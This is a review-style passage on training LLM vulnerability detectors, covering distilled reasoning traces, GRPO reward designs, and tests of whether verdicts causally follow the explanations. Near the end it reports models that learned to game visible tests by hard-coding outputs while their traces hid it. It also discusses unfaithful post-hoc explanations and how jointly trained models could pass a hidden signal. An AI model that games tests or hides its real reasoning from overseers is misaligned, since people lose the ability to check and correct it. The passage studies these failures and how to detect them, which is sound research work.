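In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to stop competitors from training students on a company's published traces, and their results also support the role of structure. They deleted a few influential sentences from each trace, starting with expressions of doubt, plans and self-checks, and left the final answer unchanged. Students trained on the edited traces did consistently worse on mathematics and exam questions. The deleted sentences contain few facts about the problem, so students apparently learn something about how to proceed from them.

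### Whether students take on the teacher's habits

Hartman and colleagues also looked for signs of the teacher's reasoning inside a student. When a language model processes a token, components called attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Some heads repeatedly focus on the same few sentences. The researchers identified these heads in a seven-billion-parameter teacher and a three-billion-parameter student, and used them to rank the sentences in 128 of the teacher's traces.

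| Measure | Maths, before training | Maths, after | Exam questions, before | Exam questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between teacher and student | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of their top five sentences | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The overlap is the number of shared sentences divided by the number that appear in either list. An overlap of 0.33 corresponds to about 2.5 shared sentences out of five, and 0.41 to about 2.9. Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's important sentences. Training brought the two models closer, but they already agreed on most of the ranking. Both models were also reading the teacher's text, so the overlap doesn't show what the student draws on when it writes its own. And a model can attend to a sentence without basing its answer on it.

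Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, examined text that the students wrote themselves. They took answers from models that had trained on a teacher's reasoning and gave each answer back to three models: the teacher, the student before training and the student after training. For a sentence of m tokens, each model's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens:

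score = exp((log p₁ + … + log pₘ) / m).

If the teacher's score is clearly higher than the untrained student's, the sentence counts as coming from the teacher. If those two scores are close but the trained student's differs from both, training has changed the probability of a sentence the student could already produce, usually by raising it.

On hard mathematics and science questions outside their training data, students wrote sentences that came from their teachers, especially near the beginning of their answers, where they analysed the question and planned. These sentences were more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. In the two smaller models, sentences that training had merely made more likely were more common in wrong answers.

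Liu and colleagues call this a correlation, and it could arise even if the student doesn't use the text. For example, a student may sound most like its teacher on questions it finds easy. Liu and colleagues also chose training examples with as many teacher-like sentences as possible, which raised one student's average accuracy from 56.2% to 58.7%. But choosing the longest examples raised it to 57.9%, so most of that gain didn't require identifying the teacher's sentences.

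Their method could be more revealing for a detector whose teacher knew the label. An experimenter could score each of the student's sentences twice with the teacher, once with the label "vulnerable" in the teacher's prompt and once with "safe":

sᵢ = log T(sentence i | code, "vulnerable", earlier text) − log T(sentence i | code, "safe", earlier text).

A sentence with a score far above zero is part of the argument for "vulnerable". If the first sentence usually had a large score and later ones added little, the student's verdict would be set at the start. Scores that built up gradually, or changed sign halfway through, would suggest that the verdict was still unsettled as the student wrote. The teacher would have to be an open model, or at least one that provides the probability of a given text.

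Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested whether students can continue a teacher's reasoning. They gave students the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and counted how often they finished it correctly. A student with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71.0% of the time on average, and one with four billion succeeded 91.9% of the time. The study didn't include a baseline in which students saw none of the solution, so the figures don't show how much the text helped. That baseline would be even more important in testing a detector, because the first quarter of a label-conditioned rationale may already state the answer.

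### A detector with and without reasoning

The strongest argument that detectors benefit from a teacher's reasoning is a comparison in *VulnLLM-R*. The developers trained the same seven-billion-parameter base model to return its answer without a trace. They tested each version on weakness types that were missing from its training data, and on Java, which was missing altogether. The table gives F1 scores:

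| Training | Python, all types | Python, unseen types | C, all types | C, unseen types | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected and summarised traces | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| No traces | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |
| Raw traces | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |

On unseen types, the finished detector leads the version without traces by 22 points in Python, 14 in Java and 9 in C. We would expect this if the student had learned a way of analysing code instead of a list of familiar patterns.

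On the full test sets, however, the version without traces scores higher, by 7 points on Python and 5 on C. The paper's main text describes the reasoning version as better, which doesn't match these figures. Because the full sets include the unseen types, the version without traces must have a larger lead on familiar types. The raw-trace version scores lower than the version without traces in four of the five columns. Training on reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee a better detector, even for new weakness types.

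The Python test set is also small. It has 142 functions, and only six of its 24 weakness types are unseen, so the 22-point lead may depend on a few dozen functions.

Another possible explanation for the lead is that the trace helps the model name the flaw without affecting its vulnerable-or-safe verdict. The developers score each model on whether it identifies the correct CWE, so a model can correctly flag a function as vulnerable and still lose credit for giving the wrong number. A model trained to answer directly may rarely produce a CWE number that was absent from its fine-tuning data. A model that first describes the problem in words is more likely to produce one, because its base model was probably trained on text about the whole catalogue. Scoring the verdicts separately would show how much of the lead remains.

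Training with reasoning didn't help Huang and colleagues' detectors tell patched functions from vulnerable ones, a less favourable result than VulnLLM-R's. Their teacher knew the label and VulnLLM-R's teachers didn't, which might account for some of the difference. But the two projects also used different data, base models and scoring, so this is only a guess.

### Learning from a trace and using one

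Even a clean lead on new weakness types wouldn't show that the detector uses its trace. The two versions differ in what they learned from and also in what they write at test time. Let A(training, test) be the accuracy of a detector, with T for "with traces" and 0 for "without". The comparison measures A(T, T) − A(0, 0), which has two parts:

A(T, T) − A(0, 0) = [A(T, 0) − A(0, 0)] + [A(T, T) − A(T, 0)].

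The first bracket is the student's gain from training on traces, even if it writes none at test time. The student models trained by Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace answered before writing any rationale, so their gain was of this kind. The second bracket is the student's gain from writing a trace before its verdict. VulnLLM-R's evaluation does not include A(T, 0), the trace-trained model's score when it has to answer without writing a trace first.

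On the unseen Python types, the score improves from 0.497 to 0.719. If the trace-trained model scored 0.70 without writing a trace, nearly all of that improvement would be in its weights, and its explanations would be almost unnecessary for its verdicts. If it scored 0.52, nearly all of the improvement would depend on writing the trace.

A model that has never answered immediately could score lower when forced to, just because the format is unfamiliar. The trainer could avoid this by including both formats in training. Half of the examples would instruct the model to explain first and half to answer directly, with every function appearing in both halves. The same model could then be tested with and without an explanation, using formats it already knew.

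A gain from writing still wouldn't prove that the content mattered, since extra tokens also give the model extra computation. The full ablation needs several students with the same base model, functions and verdicts:

| Student | Training output | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | verdict only | the starting point |
| 2 | verdict, then explanation | whether explanations help without coming before the verdict |
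| 3 | explanation, then verdict, mixed with direct answers | whether writing first adds anything |
| 4 | explanation of another function with the same verdict, then verdict | whether the explanation has to fit the code |
| 5 | filler of the same length, then verdict | whether extra tokens are enough |

Student 4 matters most for label-conditioned rationales. It is trained on explanations that indicate the verdict as reliably as the real ones but describe the wrong code. If it detected flaws as well as student 3, the real explanations would have contributed little beyond indicating the verdict. If student 3 did better, the match between explanation and code would have mattered during training. Only changing student 3's traces at test time could show whether that match still mattered to the verdict.

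Patch pairs would make the best test set, because a student can't distinguish the two versions by their general subject. Student 3 should also have two variants, one whose teacher was given the label and one whose teacher had to find the answer. If early guessing is the problem, verdicts should be nearly fixed after one sentence in the first variant but still open to change in the second.

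## Can training make the verdict depend on the explanation?

Training can make a detector's explanations, and often its verdicts, more accurate. Showing that training has made the verdict depend on the explanation is harder, because most studies of vulnerability detectors compare the explanation with the code or a reference answer, not with whatever decided the verdict. The direct evidence that training can create this dependence comes from models trained on other tasks.

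### Learning from groups of answers

Most of these projects begin with SFT and continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward scores them. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The detector writes several answers about the same function, each with a trace and a verdict, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

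Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right verdict gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and three of eight answers are right. Each right answer then gets an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so a right verdict also reinforces every sentence before it. If all eight verdicts are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that function.

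### Right by luck

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved that GRPO can improve reasoning even when the reward depends only on the final answer. Let p be the share of answers with correct reasoning, α the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the chance after incorrect reasoning. In large groups, the average advantages are

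correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training favours correct reasoning as long as α is greater than β. But the effect shrinks with the gap between them, and bad reasoning often leads to the right verdict when there are only two to choose from. Here are two invented cases, both with p = 20% and α = 90%:

| | Maths problem with a numerical answer | Vulnerable or safe |
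|---|---|---|
| Right answers after incorrect reasoning (β) | 5% | 50% |
| Average advantage of correct reasoning | +1.64 | +0.65 |
| Average advantage of incorrect reasoning | −0.41 | −0.16 |
| Share of right answers with incorrect reasoning | 18% | 69% |

In the right-hand column, more than two-thirds of the answers that training reinforces contain bad reasoning. The real share may be higher. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) examined 400 answers from the general model Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning it. The model correctly called the code vulnerable in 138 of them, but by their figures only about 15 of those identified the real cause.

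Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as the model drops spurious associations. With patch pairs it can't fall far, because reasoning unrelated to the flaw will still lead to the right verdict about half the time. For some functions the gap can even be negative. If careless reasoning leads to a verdict of "vulnerable" 95% of the time and careful reasoning leads to the right verdict 90% of the time, GRPO will favour careless reasoning on vulnerable functions. The patched versions have the opposite effect, which is a good reason to train on both.

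The theorem also doesn't require the answer to come from the reasoning. A detector that spots the flaw while reading the code will tend to write a correct trace and return the right verdict, so α will exceed β even if the verdict doesn't depend on the trace. Wen and colleagues experimented on mathematics and had a language model judge whether the reasoning was correct. The trained model beat its base model on this measure at every number of attempts up to 1,024, but that doesn't show whether its reasoning was faithful.

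### Paying for a good explanation

An obvious remedy is to reward the explanation as well as the verdict. In *From SFT to RL*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on traces from DeepSeek-R1, then trained it further with GRPO under four rewards. The data were C and C++ patch pairs with surrounding code.

| Reward | What earns it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | the right verdict | ended below the SFT model |
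| Weakness type | the right CWE, or its direct parent or child | collapsed into calling nearly everything safe |
| Root cause | a judge model finds that the stated cause matches the vulnerability record and patch | improved on the SFT model |
| Specification | a judge scores the flaw's type, location and cause against a checklist written for that function | improved further |

The weakness-type reward failed because "safe" is much easier to get right than a CWE number. With the specification reward, the model handled both versions of a pair correctly 21.1% of the time, up from 15.0% after SFT. This score requires the right root cause, so it favours models trained on root causes. If the verdict reward improved the verdicts but damaged the explanations, the score could still have fallen.

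The same study also tested label-conditioned rationales. One student trained on traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote without help, after a judge had removed the incorrect ones. Another trained on traces written with access to the CWE, vulnerability description, commit message and patch. The first student scored three times as high on patch pairs. The second invented vulnerability identifiers that weren't in its input, and it did worse than a model trained on its teacher's answers with the reasoning removed. The teacher had seen much more than the label, so the label alone may not explain the result. But this is stronger evidence against such rationales than a comparison between unrelated projects.

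Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VULPO*, used almost the same judged reward:

R = 0.4 × verdict + 0.2 × location + 0.4 × reasoning.

The verdict scores +1 or −1. Location and reasoning each score 0, 0.5 or 1, and they count only if the verdict is right. A perfect answer about `store_name` gets a total of 1, and a right verdict with a useless explanation gets 0.4. An answer that explains the unchecked `memcpy` perfectly but gives the verdict "safe" gets −0.4, the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. The method also gives more weight to vulnerable functions and to functions that the model usually gets wrong.

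VULPO raised the pair score from 15.0% to 22.6%. The researchers trained other versions with only the verdict reward and with the verdict and location rewards, and found that adding the reasoning reward brought the largest improvement. But in about 66% of pairs, the trained model did not report the flaw in either version.

The gain in correctness looks real. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made one mistake in 400 answers that Li and colleagues checked by hand, and a different judge scored the trained model at 22.3%. GPT-4.1 mini made 59 mistakes on the same answers, mostly on those with roughly the right weakness type but wrong reasoning. Li and colleagues also list better "faithfulness" among their findings, but their judges compared the traces with vulnerability records and patches, which measures only correctness.

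### Better explanations for the same decision

A judged reward can even make explanations less faithful. Suppose a detector writes eight answers about `store_name`, all with the verdict "vulnerable", and the judge accepts every verdict. Four answers identify `strcpy` as the cause and receive a reward of 0.4, while the other four identify `memcpy` and receive 1. VULPO subtracts the group's mean, 0.7, without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.3 and +0.3. The rewards differ only because of the explanations, and training makes the `memcpy` explanation more likely.

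Now suppose that `strcpy` decided all eight verdicts. The four answers that named `strcpy` as the flaw were wrong about the code, but they faithfully reflected how the detector reached its verdicts. Training replaces them with unfaithful answers that describe the code correctly. The judge's scores go up, and the explanations no longer show that the detector wrongly relies on `strcpy`.

Patch pairs make it harder for a detector to earn reward by flagging every `strcpy`. After a developer adds the length check, `strcpy` is still there, so the detector labels the patched code vulnerable too and loses reward. To avoid that loss, it has to respond to the check. But as with SFT, it would score just as well if it took the verdict directly from the code instead of from its explanation.

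Anyone could test this using the models released with *From SFT to RL*. They could swap in opposite arguments before and after reinforcement learning and compare how often the verdict flips.

### Evidence that a program can check

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, replaced the judge with a *code property graph*, a map of a program that records its statements and how control and data pass between them. Their detector, VulAgentRL, is a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model that can query the graph for a function's callers, for example, before it gives a verdict. It must also cite the numbered points in the graph that support the verdict. A program then compares these numbers with the ones that the teacher, Claude Opus 4.7, cited:

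R = 0.6 × right verdict + 0.2 × overlap with the teacher's evidence + 0.2 × right CWE.

A right verdict alone earns 0.6, while a wrong verdict earns at most 0.2, even with perfect evidence and the right CWE. The paper puts this maximum at 0.4, but its own rules award the CWE points only when the verdict is right.

| Training | Pairs with both verdicts right | Queries per function |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.4% | 7.6 |
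| SFT, then verdict reward | 27.7% | 5.6 |
| Verdict and CWE rewards | 28.9% | 4.6 |
| Verdict, CWE and evidence rewards | 37.8% | 4.3 |

These scores count only verdicts, so the evidence reward improved the verdicts as well as the look of the reports. The verdict reward also helped slightly here but did harm in *From SFT to RL*, which may be because the scoring differed. The test set is only about a tenth of 1,122 functions, so the last gain of 8.9 points amounts to roughly ten pairs.

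Li and colleagues tried to avoid after-the-fact justifications by giving the teacher only a CWE number as a hint. But the teacher got a hint for every vulnerable function and none for safe ones, so it could have inferred the label from whether there was a hint. The evidence reward also measures agreement with the teacher rather than faithfulness, so a detector could look up and cite the right lines after basing its verdict on the function's general appearance.

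The design allows an experiment that the study doesn't include. When the detector requests the callers of `store_name`, the experimenter could return a caller that limits `len` to 64 in one run and a caller that passes `len` unchecked in another. If the verdict is the same in both runs, the detector didn't use the evidence it requested.

DAGVul, from *Beyond True or False*, has a program check the structure of the explanation. The model must write its reasoning as a graph in which each step names the earlier steps it depends on. For `store_name`, that might be:

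1. `buf` has room for 64 bytes. (fact from the code)
2. `memcpy` copies `len` bytes into `buf`. (fact from the code)
3. `len` can exceed 64, because nothing limits it. (inference from Step 2)
4. The copy can write past the end of `buf`. (conclusion from Steps 1 and 3: confirmed flaw)

One part of the reward is for a complete structure, in which every chain of steps reaches a conclusion. The other is for a conclusion that a judge model matches to the known answer. The table shows reasoning F1 on 114 functions:

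| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-Nemo-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on linked steps | 63.4% | 56.3% |
| SFT, then both rewards | 71.0% | 61.1% |
| Without the structure reward | 64.7% | 59.8% |
| Without the conclusion reward | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| GRPO on ordinary traces with the judged reward | 58.1% | 56.6% |

Both parts seem to help, though differences of a few points mean little with so few functions. The share of complete graphs rose from 33% to 73% for Qwen and from 45% to 68% for Llama, but more than a quarter of each model's graphs were still incomplete.

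DAGVul also uses a rule to set the verdict from the explanation's conclusions. The code counts as vulnerable if any conclusion confirms a flaw and as safe if every conclusion is that the code is safe, so the verdict can't contradict the conclusions. But the same model writes those conclusions while it can see the code, and it can write "from Steps 1 and 3" without using either. The reported scores measure structure and agreement with the known cause, not faithfulness. Testing faithfulness would mean changing Step 3 to "`len` never exceeds 64" and checking whether Step 4 changes too.

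### Changing the training examples

In *VISION*, Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025) changed the training data instead of the reward. They had GPT-4o-mini make a small edit to each function to add or remove an input-validation flaw (CWE-20), then trained a detector on both the original and edited functions. The detector is a graph neural network, not a language model, and it doesn't write explanations. Its accuracy rose from 51.8% to 97.8%, and its accuracy on matched pairs rose from 4.5% to 95.8%.

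Much of the improvement may come from how the dataset was built. Nearly all of the original functions were safe, so 13,349 of the 13,778 vulnerable examples are edited versions, and the same number of the 13,778 safe examples are originals. If the test data have the same mix, a detector that recognised GPT-4o-mini's edits and called them all vulnerable would score 97%. In the paper's example, the edit adds a parameter named `user_input`, which makes it easy to recognise. However, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 0.7% to 85.5%, which would be evidence against this shortcut if the groups separate edited code from original code.

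Egea and colleagues also examined what the detector responds to, using a tool that highlights the statements behind each prediction. However, they had no written explanations to compare the highlights with.

The same approach could help detectors that do write explanations, especially if the data included edits that look like fixes but leave the flaw in place, such as the 4,096-byte check. But like the penalty against fix reversal, it would strengthen the link between the code and the verdict, and the explanation could still have no effect on the verdict.

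### Training the verdict to follow the text

Training can also reward agreement between the trace and the verdict. Answer-consistent reinforcement learning does this with models that handle images and text. It shuffles the answer options, has the model answer again using the same trace, and gives the full reward only if both answers are right and agree. This discourages traces that contradict the verdict, but the model can still guess early and use the trace to defend its guess.

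An older idea goes further. In *SCOTT* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained small models to answer general questions, and had the teacher write rationales for wrong answers as well as right ones. Besides the usual SFT loss, the student had to minimise

−log p(wrong answer | question, rationale for the wrong answer).

For `store_name`, the student would read an argument that every copy fits and learn to answer "safe", although the code is vulnerable. Unlike ordinary SFT, this objective penalises a student that takes its verdict straight from the code, because the code and the argument support different verdicts. Wang and colleagues found that the students they trained this way followed their rationales more closely than ordinary students did, with similar accuracy.

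Trying this on vulnerabilities would require little new data. R2Vul's teacher model already generated arguments for the wrong verdict, but its developers used them as examples of what not to write. However, a detector trained to follow its reasoning trace will also follow a mistaken one. A security team might reasonably prefer a detector that corrects the mistake, as long as it writes down the correction.

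Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, left the reward alone and changed how GRPO updates the model. They wanted information to pass from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer, without a direct route from prompt to answer. They tried four changes:

| Method | What changes during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | the answer can't attend to the prompt |
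| Gradient mask | the answer can attend to the prompt, but training doesn't reinforce those connections |
| CoT Gradient | only the trace's tokens contribute directly to changes in the weights |
| FACT | a disturbance is added to the model's internal representation of the prompt, and the model learns to cope with it |

In one experiment, a small Gemma model solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary GRPO taught the model to follow the guess and rarely mention it. All four methods made it mention the guess far more often. The researchers then changed the guess in either the prompt or the trace and measured how much the model's answer probabilities moved:

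score = (shift from the trace − shift from the prompt) / (shift from the trace + shift from the prompt).

A score of +1 means that only the trace mattered, and −1 means that only the prompt did. Under ordinary GRPO, the score became increasingly negative. With the two masks and CoT Gradient, it stayed near or above zero, while FACT's results were less consistent. This score directly tests causal faithfulness and is more convincing than the study's gradient-based measures, which track something close to what the training changes.

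In another experiment, models were rewarded for repairing faulty code so that it passed tests they could see, and they learned to cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs. After ordinary training, their traces almost never showed the cheating. CoT Gradient, FACT and the update mask made it show much more often, but the models kept cheating. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with CoT Gradient followed wrong hints about as often as one trained normally, but its traces usually reflected the hint.

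Jia and colleagues didn't train vulnerability detectors. If their results carried over, a detector might still base its verdicts on `strcpy`, and its explanations might start to reflect that. Its security analysis would be no better, but its developers could see what to fix.

Even then, the verdict wouldn't have to follow from the trace, because the model can attend to the code again once training ends. Keeping the block in place permanently wouldn't fully solve this. The model attends to the code while computing its internal representation of each word in the trace, so those representations can carry information about the code that the words leave out.

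### A detector that sees only the explanation

The way to close that gap is to give a separate model the explanation without the code. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) partly did this in *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, with a system called VulnLens. GPT-5.4 describes each function from seven angles, including memory access, object lifetime and control flow. It isn't given the label and is told not to give a verdict. For a function in the QEMU emulator that reads `edid_blob[s->reg]`, for instance, it noted that no visible check keeps `s->reg` within range. A separately trained detector then decides whether the function is vulnerable.

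But that detector reads the code along with the descriptions, and its design feeds the code's own representation straight into the final step. The researchers tested how much the descriptions contributed:

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with code and descriptions | 75.5% | 82.3% | 77.2% |
| Trained and tested with code only | 67.9% | 73.7% | 69.9% |
| Trained with both, tested without descriptions | 71.3% | 57.9% | 67.1% |
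| Trained with other functions' descriptions | 62.0% | 75.6% | 66.8% |

Recall fell by 24 points when Trad and colleagues withheld the descriptions, so some verdicts depended on having them. They acknowledge that the unfamiliar input may account for part of the fall, because the detector had always been given descriptions before. A fairer test would give the finished detector another function's descriptions, but they shuffled descriptions only during training.

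The descriptions' accuracy mattered little. Two reviewers each rated at least 205 of 210 descriptions from GPT-5.4 fully correct, but only 122 and 138 of 210 from a smaller DeepSeek model. Yet switching to the DeepSeek descriptions lowered the detector's F1 by just 0.8 points. The detector may pick up rough cues from the text, or fall back on the code when the text is wrong. General subject matter could also have helped, because the safe test functions were a random sample rather than patched versions of the vulnerable ones.

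The most important comparison here would be with a detector trained and tested on the explanations alone. Its verdict would depend only on the explanation, v = g(e), instead of on both the code and the explanation, v = g(x, e). Editing the code could then change the verdict only by changing the explanation, so the verdict would be causally faithful by design.

That guarantee is limited. The model that writes the explanation might still choose a verdict first and then select facts to support it. The model that reads the explanation might respond to the phrase "no visible check" regardless of what is unchecked. If the two models were trained together to produce correct verdicts, they could also develop a private signal, such as opening with "The function" for vulnerable code and "This function" for safe code. A two-way verdict takes only one bit, so the rest of the explanation could have no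 effect on it. VulnLens avoids this problem because it doesn't train GPT-5.4 alongside the detector. In other systems, a third model could paraphrase each explanation before the second model reads it, to disrupt any such signal.

The explanation would also have to contain everything the verdict requires. If it is only that `store_name` "checks the length before copying", the reader can't tell the real fix from the 4,096-byte check that still lets the buffer overflow.
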